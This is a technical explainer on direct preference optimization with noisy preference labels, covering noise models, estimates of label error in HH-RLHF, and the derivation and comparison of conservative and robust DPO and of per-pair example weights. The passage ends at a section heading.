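# Weighting individual examples to correct noisy preference labels in direct preference optimization

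## Direct preference optimization and what a wrong label does to it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. The model answers a prompt twice, an annotator (a person or another model) records which answer is better, and training then makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. DPO replaces both steps with an ordinary classification loss over a fixed set of labelled pairs.

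Some of those labels are wrong. Annotators misread, get tired or prefer a fluent but false response, and DPO then trains the model toward the worse response in each mislabeled pair. One remedy keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a number, the example weight, so that doubtful labels count for less. Whether a given set of weights helps depends on how an uncorrected wrong label affects the model and on how many labels are wrong. A short derivation gives the effect of a wrong label, but the number of wrong labels is much harder to establish than one might assume from the commonly quoted figures.

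### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, a and b, and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. The response labelled as preferred is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response, even when the label is wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward, and the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is sigmoid(reward of a − reward of b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If a's reward is higher by 2.2, the probability is 0.9, so one careful annotator in ten still picks b by chance.

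RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training. This problem has an exact solution. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π0(y) for the reference model's probability. Then

π(y) = π0(y) · exp(reward of y / β) / Z

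where Z is a normalizing constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z is impractical, since it is a sum over every possible response, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. The result is the margin:

u = β log(π(a)/π0(a)) − β log(π(b)/π0(b))

The language model thus doubles as a reward model, and sigmoid(u) is its probability that a beats b. The observed margin m is the same difference taken as chosen minus rejected, so m = u when the label favours a and m = −u when it favours b. With p = sigmoid(m) as the model's probability for the label that the annotator recorded, the DPO loss for one pair is

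loss = −log sigmoid(m) = −log p

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair.

### The gradient weight

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with both gradients scaled by β times sigmoid(−m). The factor sigmoid(−m), which equals 1 − p, is the gradient weight. It starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 as the model comes to rank the chosen response well above the rejected one, and approaches 1 if the model ranks the rejected response well above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting useful because it emphasizes pairs that the model still orders incorrectly, and they found that a version without the factor could make the language model degenerate.

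Liang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (2024) that the same factor does damage when the label is wrong. The better the model has learned the correct preference, the more strongly a wrong label pushes against it. For example, if response a is better and the model has learned a margin of u = 2.20, a correct label has a gradient weight of 0.10. A flipped label has m = −2.20 and a gradient weight of 0.90, nine times as much.

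### Where training ends

To see where these pulls balance, hold one pair fixed and imagine many labels for it. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, set the problem up this way. Let η, the clean preference probability, be the chance that an annotator who makes no labelling error prefers a to b. The expected DPO loss on the pair is

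L(u) = −η log sigmoid(u) − (1 − η) log sigmoid(−u)

Its derivative with respect to u simplifies to sigmoid(u) − η, which is zero exactly when sigmoid(u) = η. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum:

u = logit(η) = log(η / (1 − η))

DPO on clean labels therefore learns only the log-odds of the preference. A pair on which people split 90 to 10 should end with a larger margin than one on which they split 60 to 40.

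Now let some labels flip. Let ε0 be the probability that "a preferred" goes into the data as "b preferred", and ε1 the probability of the opposite mistake. A recorded label favours a in two cases: the annotator's preference was a and survived, or it was b and flipped. The observed preference probability is

q = (1 − ε0)η + ε1(1 − η) = ε1 + (1 − ε0 − ε1)η

Nothing else in the derivation changes. Training sees q where it should see η, and it ends at u = logit(q).

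Suppose that η = 0.9 and that labels flip at a rate of 0.2 in both directions. Then q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the optimal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. With 100 clean labels, the gradient balances at the clean optimum because 90 labels for a at weight 0.10 and 10 labels for b at weight 0.90 each total 9. With the flips, there are 74 labels for a and 26 for b, so the totals at the same weights are 7.4 and 23.4, and the margin shrinks until the two totals match again. The odds of a against b, relative to the reference model, are exp(u/β), so they fall by a larger factor than the margin does. With β = 0.5, the clean optimum multiplies those odds by 81 and the noisy one by about 8.

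The order of the two responses is preserved, though, as it always is when the two flip rates are equal and below one half. In that case q − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(η − 0.5), so q and η lie on the same side of 0.5. Equal flip rates instead shrink the margin between the responses. Even for a pair with no real disagreement (η = 1), the margin cannot exceed logit(1 − ε), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2.

Unequal rates can do worse by reversing the preference. With η = 0.6, ε0 = 0.3 and ε1 = 0.1, the observed probability is q = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46. The clean margin is +0.41 and the noisy one is −0.16, so DPO trains the model to favor the response that most people like less. More data of the same kind makes this error more certain. At these rates, the reversal affects every pair with η between 0.5 and 0.67, where only a small majority prefers one response.

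β appears nowhere in logit(q). It sets how far the probabilities move for a given margin, but it cannot repair a margin that is wrong. What can repair it is a suitable ratio between the weights on labels for a and labels for b.

The analysis so far assumes a model that can set each margin separately and has unlimited labels. A real network shares its parameters across pairs and usually sees one label for each, so a wrong label competes with the labels on similar pairs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tracked this competition during one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. It followed 3,869 records whose labels another language model, acting as arbitrator, had judged faulty. At step 100, the loss on these records was nearly the same as on clean ones, but the gradients of 56.7% of them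 already opposed the direction that training later took, compared with 37.0% of clean records. By step 1,200, the loss averaged 0.953 on the faulty records, against 0.543 on clean records and 0.69 for an untrained model. The trained model ranked the recorded choice first on only 41% of the faulty records, against 71% of the clean ones, so it had learned the opposite of many faulty labels.

Correct labels on similar examples can therefore outweigh a minority of wrong ones, at least in a single pass over the data. The wrong labels still do some harm, since each keeps a high gradient weight for as long as the model ranks the pair correctly. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the overall effect. They trained a large reward model, treated its preferences as the true labels, corrupted those labels at controlled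 rates, and ran DPO on the result for summarization and dialogue. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only at 50%. This fits the algebra, since equal flip rates below one half preserve the preference order, but the factor 1 − 2ε that scales the signal approaches zero as ε nears one half. Raising β did not restore performance in the noisy runs and sometimes made it worse. Liang and colleagues report that DPO is more sensitive to noise than this, with win rates dropping markedly at 10% artificial flips.

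### Four models of the noise

The proposals for weighting differ first of all in what they let the flip rate depend on.

| Noise model | The flip rate depends on | Observed preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| One flip rate | nothing | q = ε + (1 − 2ε)η |
| Two rates | which response the annotator prefers | q = ε1 + (1 − ε0 − ε1)η |
| A rate per annotator | who labelled the pair | q = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)η |
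| A rate per pair | the prompt and the responses | q(z) = ε(z) + (1 − 2ε(z))η(z) |

In the table, r is an annotator's reliability, the probability that their label is correct, and z is a prompt with its two responses.

A single rate ε is the easiest to work with. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use one in *Provably Robust DPO*. They require ε to be below one half and assume in their theory that the learner knows it, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

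Using two error rates makes sense only if the names a and b tell us something about the responses. If the names are assigned at random, any bias averages out into one common rate, but this doesn't happen if a is always the response that the annotator sees first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested language models as judges on pairs of deliberately similar answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of pairs, favoured the first position on 30% and favoured the second on 5%. Claude-v1 favoured the first position on 75%. These judges are long out of date and the test was hard by design, but the results show how ε1 can exceed ε0. Randomizing the order corrects for position bias but not for a preference for longer answers, which doesn't depend on where they appear.

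A rate per annotator suits data labelled by many people who vary in care, provided that the dataset records who labelled what. A rate per pair is the most general of the four, and Qu and colleagues go further by letting both ε0 and ε1 vary by pair. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that noise rates typically vary by pair, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more inconsistent labels. The audit by Song and colleagues supports this. They scored each HH-RLHF record by how much showing a model similar records as examples changed the probability it gave to the record's label. Their arbitrator found fault with 11.2% of records with unremarkable scores and about 35% of those at either extreme, a threefold difference that a single ε would average over.

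### Flips and honest disagreement

A label is flipped when it differs from the one the annotator would have given by judging properly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such label noise from preference ambiguity, giving the example of a detailed answer that one user wants and another finds too verbose. Neither user is mistaken, so in the notation above their disagreement belongs in η, and only flips belong in ε.

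Labels alone cannot separate the true preference rate η from the error rate ε. Suppose that 74% of labels on some kind of pair favour a. People might really split 74 to 26, with no labelling errors. They might split 90 to 10, with a fifth of the labels flipped. Or everyone might prefer a, with 26% of the labels flipped. All three give q = 0.74, and the probability of any set of labels depends only on q, so collecting more of these labels cannot show which explanation is right. With one label per pair, even q is hard to estimate for an individual pair. Training can estimate q by pooling similar pairs, but pooling still doesn't separate η from ε. Separating them requires repeat judgments by the same person, annotators whose habits show across many pairs, a set of trusted labels, or an assumption.

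A method that treats the 26% as error will push the margin towards infinity and remove the minority's preferences from the model, while one that treats it as opinion will reproduce the labelling mistakes.

Some labels may also be neither preferences nor random slips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place annotators' answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", where the annotator holds no view, to settled preferences. They found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and directional in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotation conditions shift the same rater's judgments. Such errors would come in correlated runs, which none of the four noise models allows for.

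### How noisy preference data are

The usual estimate is that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. This range comes from the abstract of a paper by Gao and colleagues, who took it from a table of figures in earlier work and did not measure it themselves. In their own experiments, they injected noise at rates they chose. Most of the figures in the table are the rates at which reward models or AI labellers disagreed with a reference label, which is itself usually one person's opinion.

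The table's only entry for human annotators is 19 to 37%, which Gao and colleagues present as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are wrong. The figures are disagreement rates from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, where two human judges agreed on 81% of votes when ties were left out and on 63% when ties counted. The labellers were 58 people described as "expert-level", mostly graduate students, rather than crowd workers. A disagreement rate differs from an error rate even if every disagreement stems from a mistake. Two annotators who each err independently at a rate ε disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so an error rate of only about 11% produces 19% disagreement. The same 19% could also occur with no errors at all, on pairs where people's preferences split 89 to 11.

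Gao and colleagues' definition of noise adds to the confusion because it counts any label that contradicts their reward model's ranking, including labels they draw from the Bradley–Terry model itself. DPO assumes and fits the randomness of Bradley–Terry sampling, but their calibration table shows that such sampling from their reward model would register as 20 to 25% noise on the summarization data and 25 to 30% on the dialogues, even with no labelling errors.

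Liang and colleagues also inferred noise from disagreement. They compared human annotators, two language models and the dataset's own labels on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with paired summaries. Agreement ranged from 57 to 76%, and they took this to mean roughly 25 to 45% noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets and cites four papers, all of them in Gao and colleagues' table. Several papers repeat the figure from the same few sources, so it looks better supported than it is.

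Audits from 2025 and 2026 look at the datasets directly. HH-RLHF has had the most attention, and the estimates for it are far apart.

| Work | What counts as a doubtful label in HH-RLHF | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, from earlier work | an AI label that misses the reference label | about 28–30% |
| *RLTHF* | a human label that a trained model ranks the other way | 25% |
| Pan and colleagues | a sample flagged by the error-finding tool Cleanlab | 39% |
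| Song and colleagues, training set | a randomly drawn record that an AI arbitrator faults | 14.9% |
| Song and colleagues, test set | the same | 18.4% |

Pan and colleagues' number is the hardest to use because they work with single responses, each labelled good or bad by itself, rather than with pairs (their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs). A chosen response may be poor and still be better than the rejected one. A tool that looks at responses one at a time will then flag its label as wrong, even though the comparison is correct. That may be why the same tool flags 48% of SHP, another set of human comparisons, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, whose annotators scored responses individually.

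*RLTHF* (2025) provides a more practical check. It reversed the labels that conflicted with its model's predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and reports that DPO performed better on the altered data than on the original. It concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong, which would mean that more than 12.5% of the original HH-RLHF labels were wrong. Alternatively, the reversals may have helped by making the labels more uniform and hence easier to learn, whether or not they were more correct.

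The figures from Song and colleagues come closest to an error rate, because the arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each record with a contrasting one and judged which label was wrong. But they collected no new human judgments, and the count depends heavily on which model arbitrates. When they gave the test pairs to two more models, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Of the 191 test labels that Gemini had judged wrong, at least one other model agreed on 118, and both agreed on 38. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how readily each model judges a label wrong.

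*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, notes that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct. It therefore evaluates each method by the model trained on the cleaned data. An error rate of around 15% for HH-RLHF seems more defensible than 40%, but neither figure rests on a settled standard of correctness.

Correcting the labels can give very different results depending on which audit supplies the flip rate. If 60% of the recorded labels on a kind of pair favour a, the clean preference η is found by solving q = ε + (1 − 2ε)η, with q = 0.6 and ε as the flip rate. With a flip rate of 0.15, the clean preference is a slight 0.64 and the margin should be 0.59. With 0.39, the share that Pan and colleagues' tool flagged, the clean preference is a near-certain 0.95 and the margin should be 3.04.

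## Correcting for a known flip rate: conservative DPO and robust DPO

Conservative DPO (2023) and robust DPO (2024) both assume that the developer knows the flip rate and that it is a single number ε below one half. For every preference pair, they compute one loss for the recorded label and one for the opposite label, then add the two with fixed weights that depend only on ε. Conservative DPO gives the opposite label a positive weight, which moves the model further from the clean optimum, whereas robust DPO gives it a negative weight, which moves the model back towards that optimum.

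### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed the conservative version in *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO* (2023). A label that is right with probability 1 − ε gets the weight 1 − ε, and its reverse gets ε:

conservative loss = −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(m) − ε log sigmoid(−m)

Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that limits overfitting by replacing a hard label with a slightly uncertain one. For a pair with a single label and no similar pairs in the data, the loss is lowest where sigmoid(m) = 1 − ε, which gives a margin m of 1.39 at a flip rate ε of 0.2. Above that margin, the gradient reverses and pushes the margin back down. This is a reasonable stopping point for an isolated label. If the two responses were equally likely to be the better one before the label was seen, and careful annotators would all agree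 on which is better, then a label that is right 80% of the time justifies 80% confidence.

The trouble starts when the model learns from many labels on similar pairs. The share of labels that favour a, which is q, already contains the noise, and smoothing adds the same noise again. Each label for a now counts as 1 − ε of a vote for a, and each label for b as ε of one, so training ends at

sigmoid(u) = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

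Smoothing applies the formula that turned η into q a second time. In the running example (η = 0.9, ε = 0.2), it lowers the target from 0.74 to 0.644. However many labels there are, conservative DPO therefore ends at a margin of 0.59, which is further from the clean margin of 2.20 than plain DPO's 1.05.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the conservative loss as an approximation of the exact loss for noisy data. If the model gives the recorded label probability p before any flip, the label appears in the noisy data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the exact loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. The conservative loss is instead the negative of the average of log p and log(1 − p), with the same weights. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the conservative loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, and its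 minimum is at a different point.

They reject both losses as biased because neither equals the clean DPO loss on average. This seems too strict for the exact loss. Its expected value is lowest where ε + (1 − 2ε) sigmoid(u) = q, and solving for sigmoid(u) gives η, so with enough data it also recovers the margin of 2.20. However, it is harder to optimize because it isn't convex in the margin.

### Robust DPO

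Chowdhury and colleagues instead look for weights that make the loss correct on average over the flips. Call the weight on the recorded label A and the weight on its reverse B. Let T be the DPO loss for the label the annotator meant to give, and R the loss for the reverse of that label. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the weighted loss is A·T + B·R. With probability ε it flips and the weighted loss is A·R + B·T. The average is

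[(1 − ε)A + εB]·T + [εA + (1 − ε)B]·R

For this to equal T at every margin, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. The second condition gives B = −εA/(1 − ε), and putting that into the first gives

A = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and B = −ε/(1 − 2ε)

These are the robust DPO weights, and their derivation also proves that the loss is unbiased. No other pair of constants makes it unbiased. At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label gets −0.33.

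The expected loss over noisy labels therefore equals the expected loss over clean ones, so both have the same minimum. Counting votes as before gives the target Aq + B(1 − q) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is the flip formula solved for η. In the example, the target is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and the margin returns to 2.20. At ε = 0, the two weights are 1 and 0 in both methods, so both reduce to ordinary DPO.

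Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari derived this construction for binary classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), allowing a different flip rate for each class. DPO is a binary classifier with the classes "a preferred" and "b preferred", so the algebra carries over unchanged. The robust DPO paper (ICML 2024) adds a bound on how far the trained model can end up from the best one. It also points out that the weights work with any loss on pairs, including the loss that trains a separate reward model for RLHF, and gives a version for rankings of more than two responses.

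### What the weights do to the gradient

A short identity makes the two methods easier to compare. Since −log sigmoid(−m) equals −log sigmoid(m) + m, the loss for the reversed label is just the DPO loss plus the margin. Substituting this into both formulas gives

conservative loss = DPO loss + ε·m

robust loss = DPO loss − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]·m

Conservative DPO thus penalizes a large observed margin, while robust DPO rewards it. When the loss is differentiated, the penalty subtracts a constant from DPO's gradient weight of 1 − p, and the reward adds one. The table gives the resulting weights in general and for ε = 0.2, before training and at the clean optimum of the running example.

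| Method | Gradient weight | Before training | Label for a, u = 2.20 | Label for b, u = 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − p − ε | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Robust DPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.83 | 0.43 | 1.23 |

At the clean optimum, robust DPO raises the gradient weight of a flipped label from DPO's 0.90 to 1.23, but it also lowers the ratio between the weight of a label for b and that of a label for a from 9 to 2.85. This ratio equals 74 divided by 26, so the 74 labels for a and the 26 for b pull equally hard in opposite directions, with a total weight of 32.1 each. Under conservative DPO, the labels for a have a negative weight at the same point, so every label of either kind pulls the margin down.

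Chowdhury and colleagues describe robust DPO as more aggressive than DPO and conservative DPO on both correct and flipped labels, and argue that it moves faster in the right direction on average because most labels are correct. Part of that speed comes from dividing the whole loss by 1 − 2ε. Without the division, the minimum is the same and the gradient weight starts at 0.5 for every flip rate, as in DPO. A higher learning rate would have much the same effect as the division, but it could not replace the constant term, which changes the ratio between the examples' weights.

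Given enough labels, neither correction changes which response the model ranks first. Conservative DPO multiplies the distance between q and 0.5 by 1 − 2ε, and robust DPO divides it by the same number. Because that number is positive, neither correction moves q across 0.5.

### A loss without a floor

When each pair has only one label, a large network trained for long enough can memorize individual pairs. Its margin on a pair then depends on that pair's own label instead of an average over the labels of similar pairs. The observed share q is in effect 1 for the recorded label, so the robust target becomes (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), or 1.33 at a flip rate of 0.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

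Plain DPO has no finite optimum on such a pair either, but its loss can't fall below zero and its gradient approaches zero as the margin grows. At an observed margin of 5, DPO's gradient weight is below 0.01. Robust DPO's is still 0.34 and never drops below 0.33, so each further unit of margin lowers the loss by at least 0.33, without limit. At a flip rate of 0.4, this minimum weight is 2, four times the weight that DPO applies before its first update. Robust DPO also keeps increasing the observed margin on mislabeled pairs once the model has memorized them. The training loss doesn't reveal this problem, because it keeps falling and turns negative.

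This doesn't contradict the proof, which averages over the flips for a model chosen independently of them. A model that has memorized the labels depends on which ones flipped. In their theory, Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the size of the parameters and the model's outputs, which keeps every margin finite. Ordinary DPO training has no such limit and has to rely on stopping early. Conservative DPO is less vulnerable because, at ε = 0.2, memorizing a label, right or wrong, can't push the margin past 1.39 in either direction.

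### Assuming the wrong flip rate

The analysis above treats ε as known. If the developer assumes a rate e that differs from the true rate, the target of robust DPO is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). The next table varies e while keeping η = 0.9 and the true flip rate at 0.2, which gives q = 0.74.

| Assumed rate e | Robust target | Robust margin | Conservative target | Conservative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
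| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | above 1 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Overestimating the flip rate does more harm than underestimating it. Assuming half the true rate still improves on plain DPO, but an overestimate of 0.06 is enough to send the margin to infinity. This happens once the assumed rate reaches 1 − q, the minority's share of the recorded labels, which is 0.26 here. The method then attributes every minority label to error and treats the preference as unanimous.

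Pairs with near-unanimous labels reach the cutoff first. If the true flip rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, every pair on which at least 87.5% of people really prefer one response has no finite margin. Even the correct average rate can produce the wrong margins when noise varies from pair to pair. Suppose half the pairs have a flip rate of 0.1 and half have a rate of 0.3, with η = 0.9 for all of them. Using the average rate of 0.2 for every pair sends the margins of the cleaner half to infinity and leaves those of the noisier half at 1.19.

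Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation, keeping the value that does best on held-out data. This is sensible for tuning, but it doesn't reliably measure how noisy the labels are. If the held-out labels contain the same flips as the training labels, the held-out DPO loss is lowest for a model with sigmoid(u) = q, which is the model trained without correction. Held-out accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model ranks the chosen response first, depends only on the order of the two responses, and with ample data the assumed rate doesn't affect that order. Any difference in accuracy between rates must therefore come from how the rate affects training on limited data. The selected rate reflects how much correction suited that run and may be far from the share of wrong labels.

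### What noise costs in data

Removing the bias makes the loss more variable. For a fixed model and a pair with margin m, the variance of the robust loss over the flips is ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)². The standard deviation is about 0.67 times the size of the margin at a flip rate of 0.2 and 2.4 times at 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance remains bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε, but dropping it also multiplies the useful signal by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it.

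Their main theorem turns this into a statement about the trained model. For n preference pairs and d trainable parameters, the error in the parameters is, with high probability, at most of the order of

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where γ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid takes over the permitted range of margins. The shortfall in reward compared with the best possible model obeys a bound of the same form, multiplied by a factor for how well the reference model's responses cover the range of possible responses. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for plain DPO on clean labels, which the three authors believe to be the first of its kind.

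The bound stays fixed as the flip rate ε rises only if the dataset size n grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². A noisy dataset must therefore be 1.6 times as large as a clean one at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4.

The result relies on three strong assumptions: the flip rate is known, the reference model covers the feature space, and the model is log-linear, which roughly means that training updates only the last layer of the network. If training updates the whole network, the bound contains an additional term that doesn't vanish as n grows. The multipliers are also ratios of two upper bounds, so the actual effect of the flipped labels can be larger or smaller than these ratios.

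For a single kind of pair, estimating η from n noisy labels as (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) has a variance of q(1 − q)/(n(1 − 2ε)²), compared with η(1 − η)/n for clean labels. The ratio of the noisy variance to the clean variance is exactly 1/(1 − 2ε)² when people are evenly split. It is larger for more lopsided pairs, because clean labels that nearly all agree vary little, while the flips add a lot of variance. At η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, it takes about 590 noisy labels to match 100 clean ones, a ratio of 5.9 rather than the 2.8 for an evenly split pair.

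With very few labels, the correction may not reduce error. In the same example, if the preference probability is estimated from only five similar pairs, the mean squared error is 0.067 with the correction and 0.064 without it (capping estimates at 0 and 1). With ten labels, it is 0.034 with the correction and 0.045 without. Robust DPO therefore depends on the model generalizing across similar pairs rather than memorizing them.

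### The experiments of 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on models that were small or dated even then, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large, released in 2019, completed IMDb film reviews, with the aim of making them positive. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of a real review, and the model wrote four continuations, which gave six pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped labels with a probability of 0.4 and trained on 10,000 pairs.

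| Training after 1,000 steps | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% flips | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, 40% flips | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO, 40% flips | 0.99 |

SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss, reached 0.90, and IPO, which uses a squared loss, reached 0.82. Robust DPO reached 0.99 within 200 steps, while plain DPO on the noisy labels fell from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400 before settling at 0.88.

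The ranking agrees with the algebra, but the task suits robust DPO unusually well. A fixed classifier decided every preference, so η was 1 for the better review and the clean margin was infinite. With 40% flips, the target margin is 0.41 for plain DPO and 0.08 for conservative DPO, while robust DPO has no upper limit, which is correct here. The experimenters also set the flip rate themselves, so they didn't have to estimate it. Mean sentiment, the measure they used, doesn't penalize a model for drifting far from its starting point. The experiment shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold exactly, but not how it performs on pairs where people really disagree.

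In the same experiment with full RLHF, a reward model trained on the flipped labels in the ordinary way led to a mean reward of 0.78, one trained with the conservative loss led to 0.87, and one trained with the robust loss led to 0.94. Smoothing the labels therefore helped in RLHF, although it did harm in DPO. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that using the same smoothed loss for reward models worked better than standard RLHF on noisy data. Because a separate reward model is then used in a further stage of training, the conservative loss may work better for reward models than its results in DPO suggest.

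The second experiment used HH-RLHF with its original labels. Of the assumed flip rates tried with GPT-2 Large (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), 0.1 gave the best test accuracy, and all later runs used it. Llama-2-13B-chat judged the model's responses against the dataset's chosen responses, and the measure was how much training improved the model's win rate. A repeat that trained Llama-2-7B used GPT-4 as the judge.

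| Method | Improvement, GPT-2 Large | Improvement, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO, e = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, e = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order as on IMDb, but the gap between robust and plain DPO is modest and the published figures come without margins of error. The comparison also favours robust DPO, because the experimenters chose the rate by robust DPO's accuracy and then used the same rate for conservative DPO. That rate, 0.1, is close to the 15% of labels that Song and colleagues' arbitrator found faulty in this dataset, but it can't confirm that figure because it was chosen for accuracy from only four values. Later proposals, including Qu and colleagues', use robust DPO as a baseline.

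### The two losses in training libraries

Most developers encounter these methods as a setting in a software library. Hugging Face's widely used TRL library used to offer both. According to an older version of the *TRL documentation*, setting `label_smoothing` to a number between 0 and 0.5 turned on conservative DPO, and adding `loss_type="robust"` changed it to robust DPO. The two methods move the margin in opposite directions, so someone who set the rate but forgot the loss type would have shrunk the margin further.

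Hugging Face's documentation as of August 2026 no longer mentions conservative DPO. The *DPO Trainer* page lists robust DPO among 15 loss types. It describes `label_smoothing` only for robust DPO, where it is the probability of a flip, and for an unrelated method called EXO. The default is 0, which turns the correction off. The page gives 0.1 as a typical value recommended by the robust DPO paper, and the sample configuration in the *Paper Index* also uses it. In the paper, however, 0.1 was only the best of four values for GPT-2 Large on one dataset. On data with fewer errors, the same setting would overstate the preferences.

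Other libraries follow TRL's older design. The DPO loss in torchtune, a PyTorch fine-tuning library, is based on TRL's code and has a `label_smoothing` argument. EasyDeL also has that argument, along with a `robust` loss type. Its documentation describes smoothing as a way to help against overconfidence, which is a fair description of conservative DPO.

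## Weights that cancel the noise exactly

Robust DPO recovers the clean optimum by giving the reversed label a negative weight, so its loss has no lower bound. Positive weights can reach the same optimum if they vary from pair to pair and depend on which response the label favours. Qu and colleagues derived the condition these weights must meet. An exact solution exists, but it depends on η, the clean preference probability, which training has to find.

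### The condition on the weights

Multiply the DPO loss on a pair by g+ if the recorded label favours a, and by g− if it favours b, where both numbers are positive. Over many labels for the same pair, a share q favours a, so the expected loss is

L(u) = −q·g+ log sigmoid(u) − (1 − q)·g− log sigmoid(−u)

Its derivative is zero when the total pull towards a equals the total pull towards b:

q·g+·(1 − sigmoid(u)) = (1 − q)·g−·sigmoid(u)

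Since sigmoid(u)/(1 − sigmoid(u)) equals e^u, rearranging and taking logarithms gives the weighted optimum:

u = logit(q) + log(g+/g−)

Weighting thus adds a single term to the margin that plain DPO would reach. The clean margin is logit(η), so the noise cancels exactly when

log(g+/g−) = logit(η) − logit(q)

In the running example (η = 0.9, ε = 0.2), the right-hand side is 2.20 − 1.05 = 1.15, so each label for a must count e^1.15 ≈ 3.16 times as much as each label for b.

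The condition fixes only this ratio. Weights of 3.16 and 1 satisfy it, as do 1 and 0.316. If both labels on a pair get the same weight, the ratio is 1 and the margin stays at logit(q), however small the weight is. Down-weighting a pair because it looks contentious therefore only limits how much the pair affects the rest of the model, and doesn't correct the pair's own margin.

Some weights described as "optimal" are not meant to satisfy the condition. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual token positions rather than whole pairs. It derives an upper bound on the bias that flips add to the gradient, and minimizes that bound with weights proportional to exp(−λ × flip probability × gradient norm). Here λ sets the strength of the effect, and the gradient norm measures how strongly that position can move the model. The analysis assumes that a weight stays the same when the two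 responses swap places. Under that assumption, and with a free margin, the weighted sum over tokens still settles at logit(q), so the noise remains in the target even though the weights can dampen the most harmful updates.

### The two-rate construction

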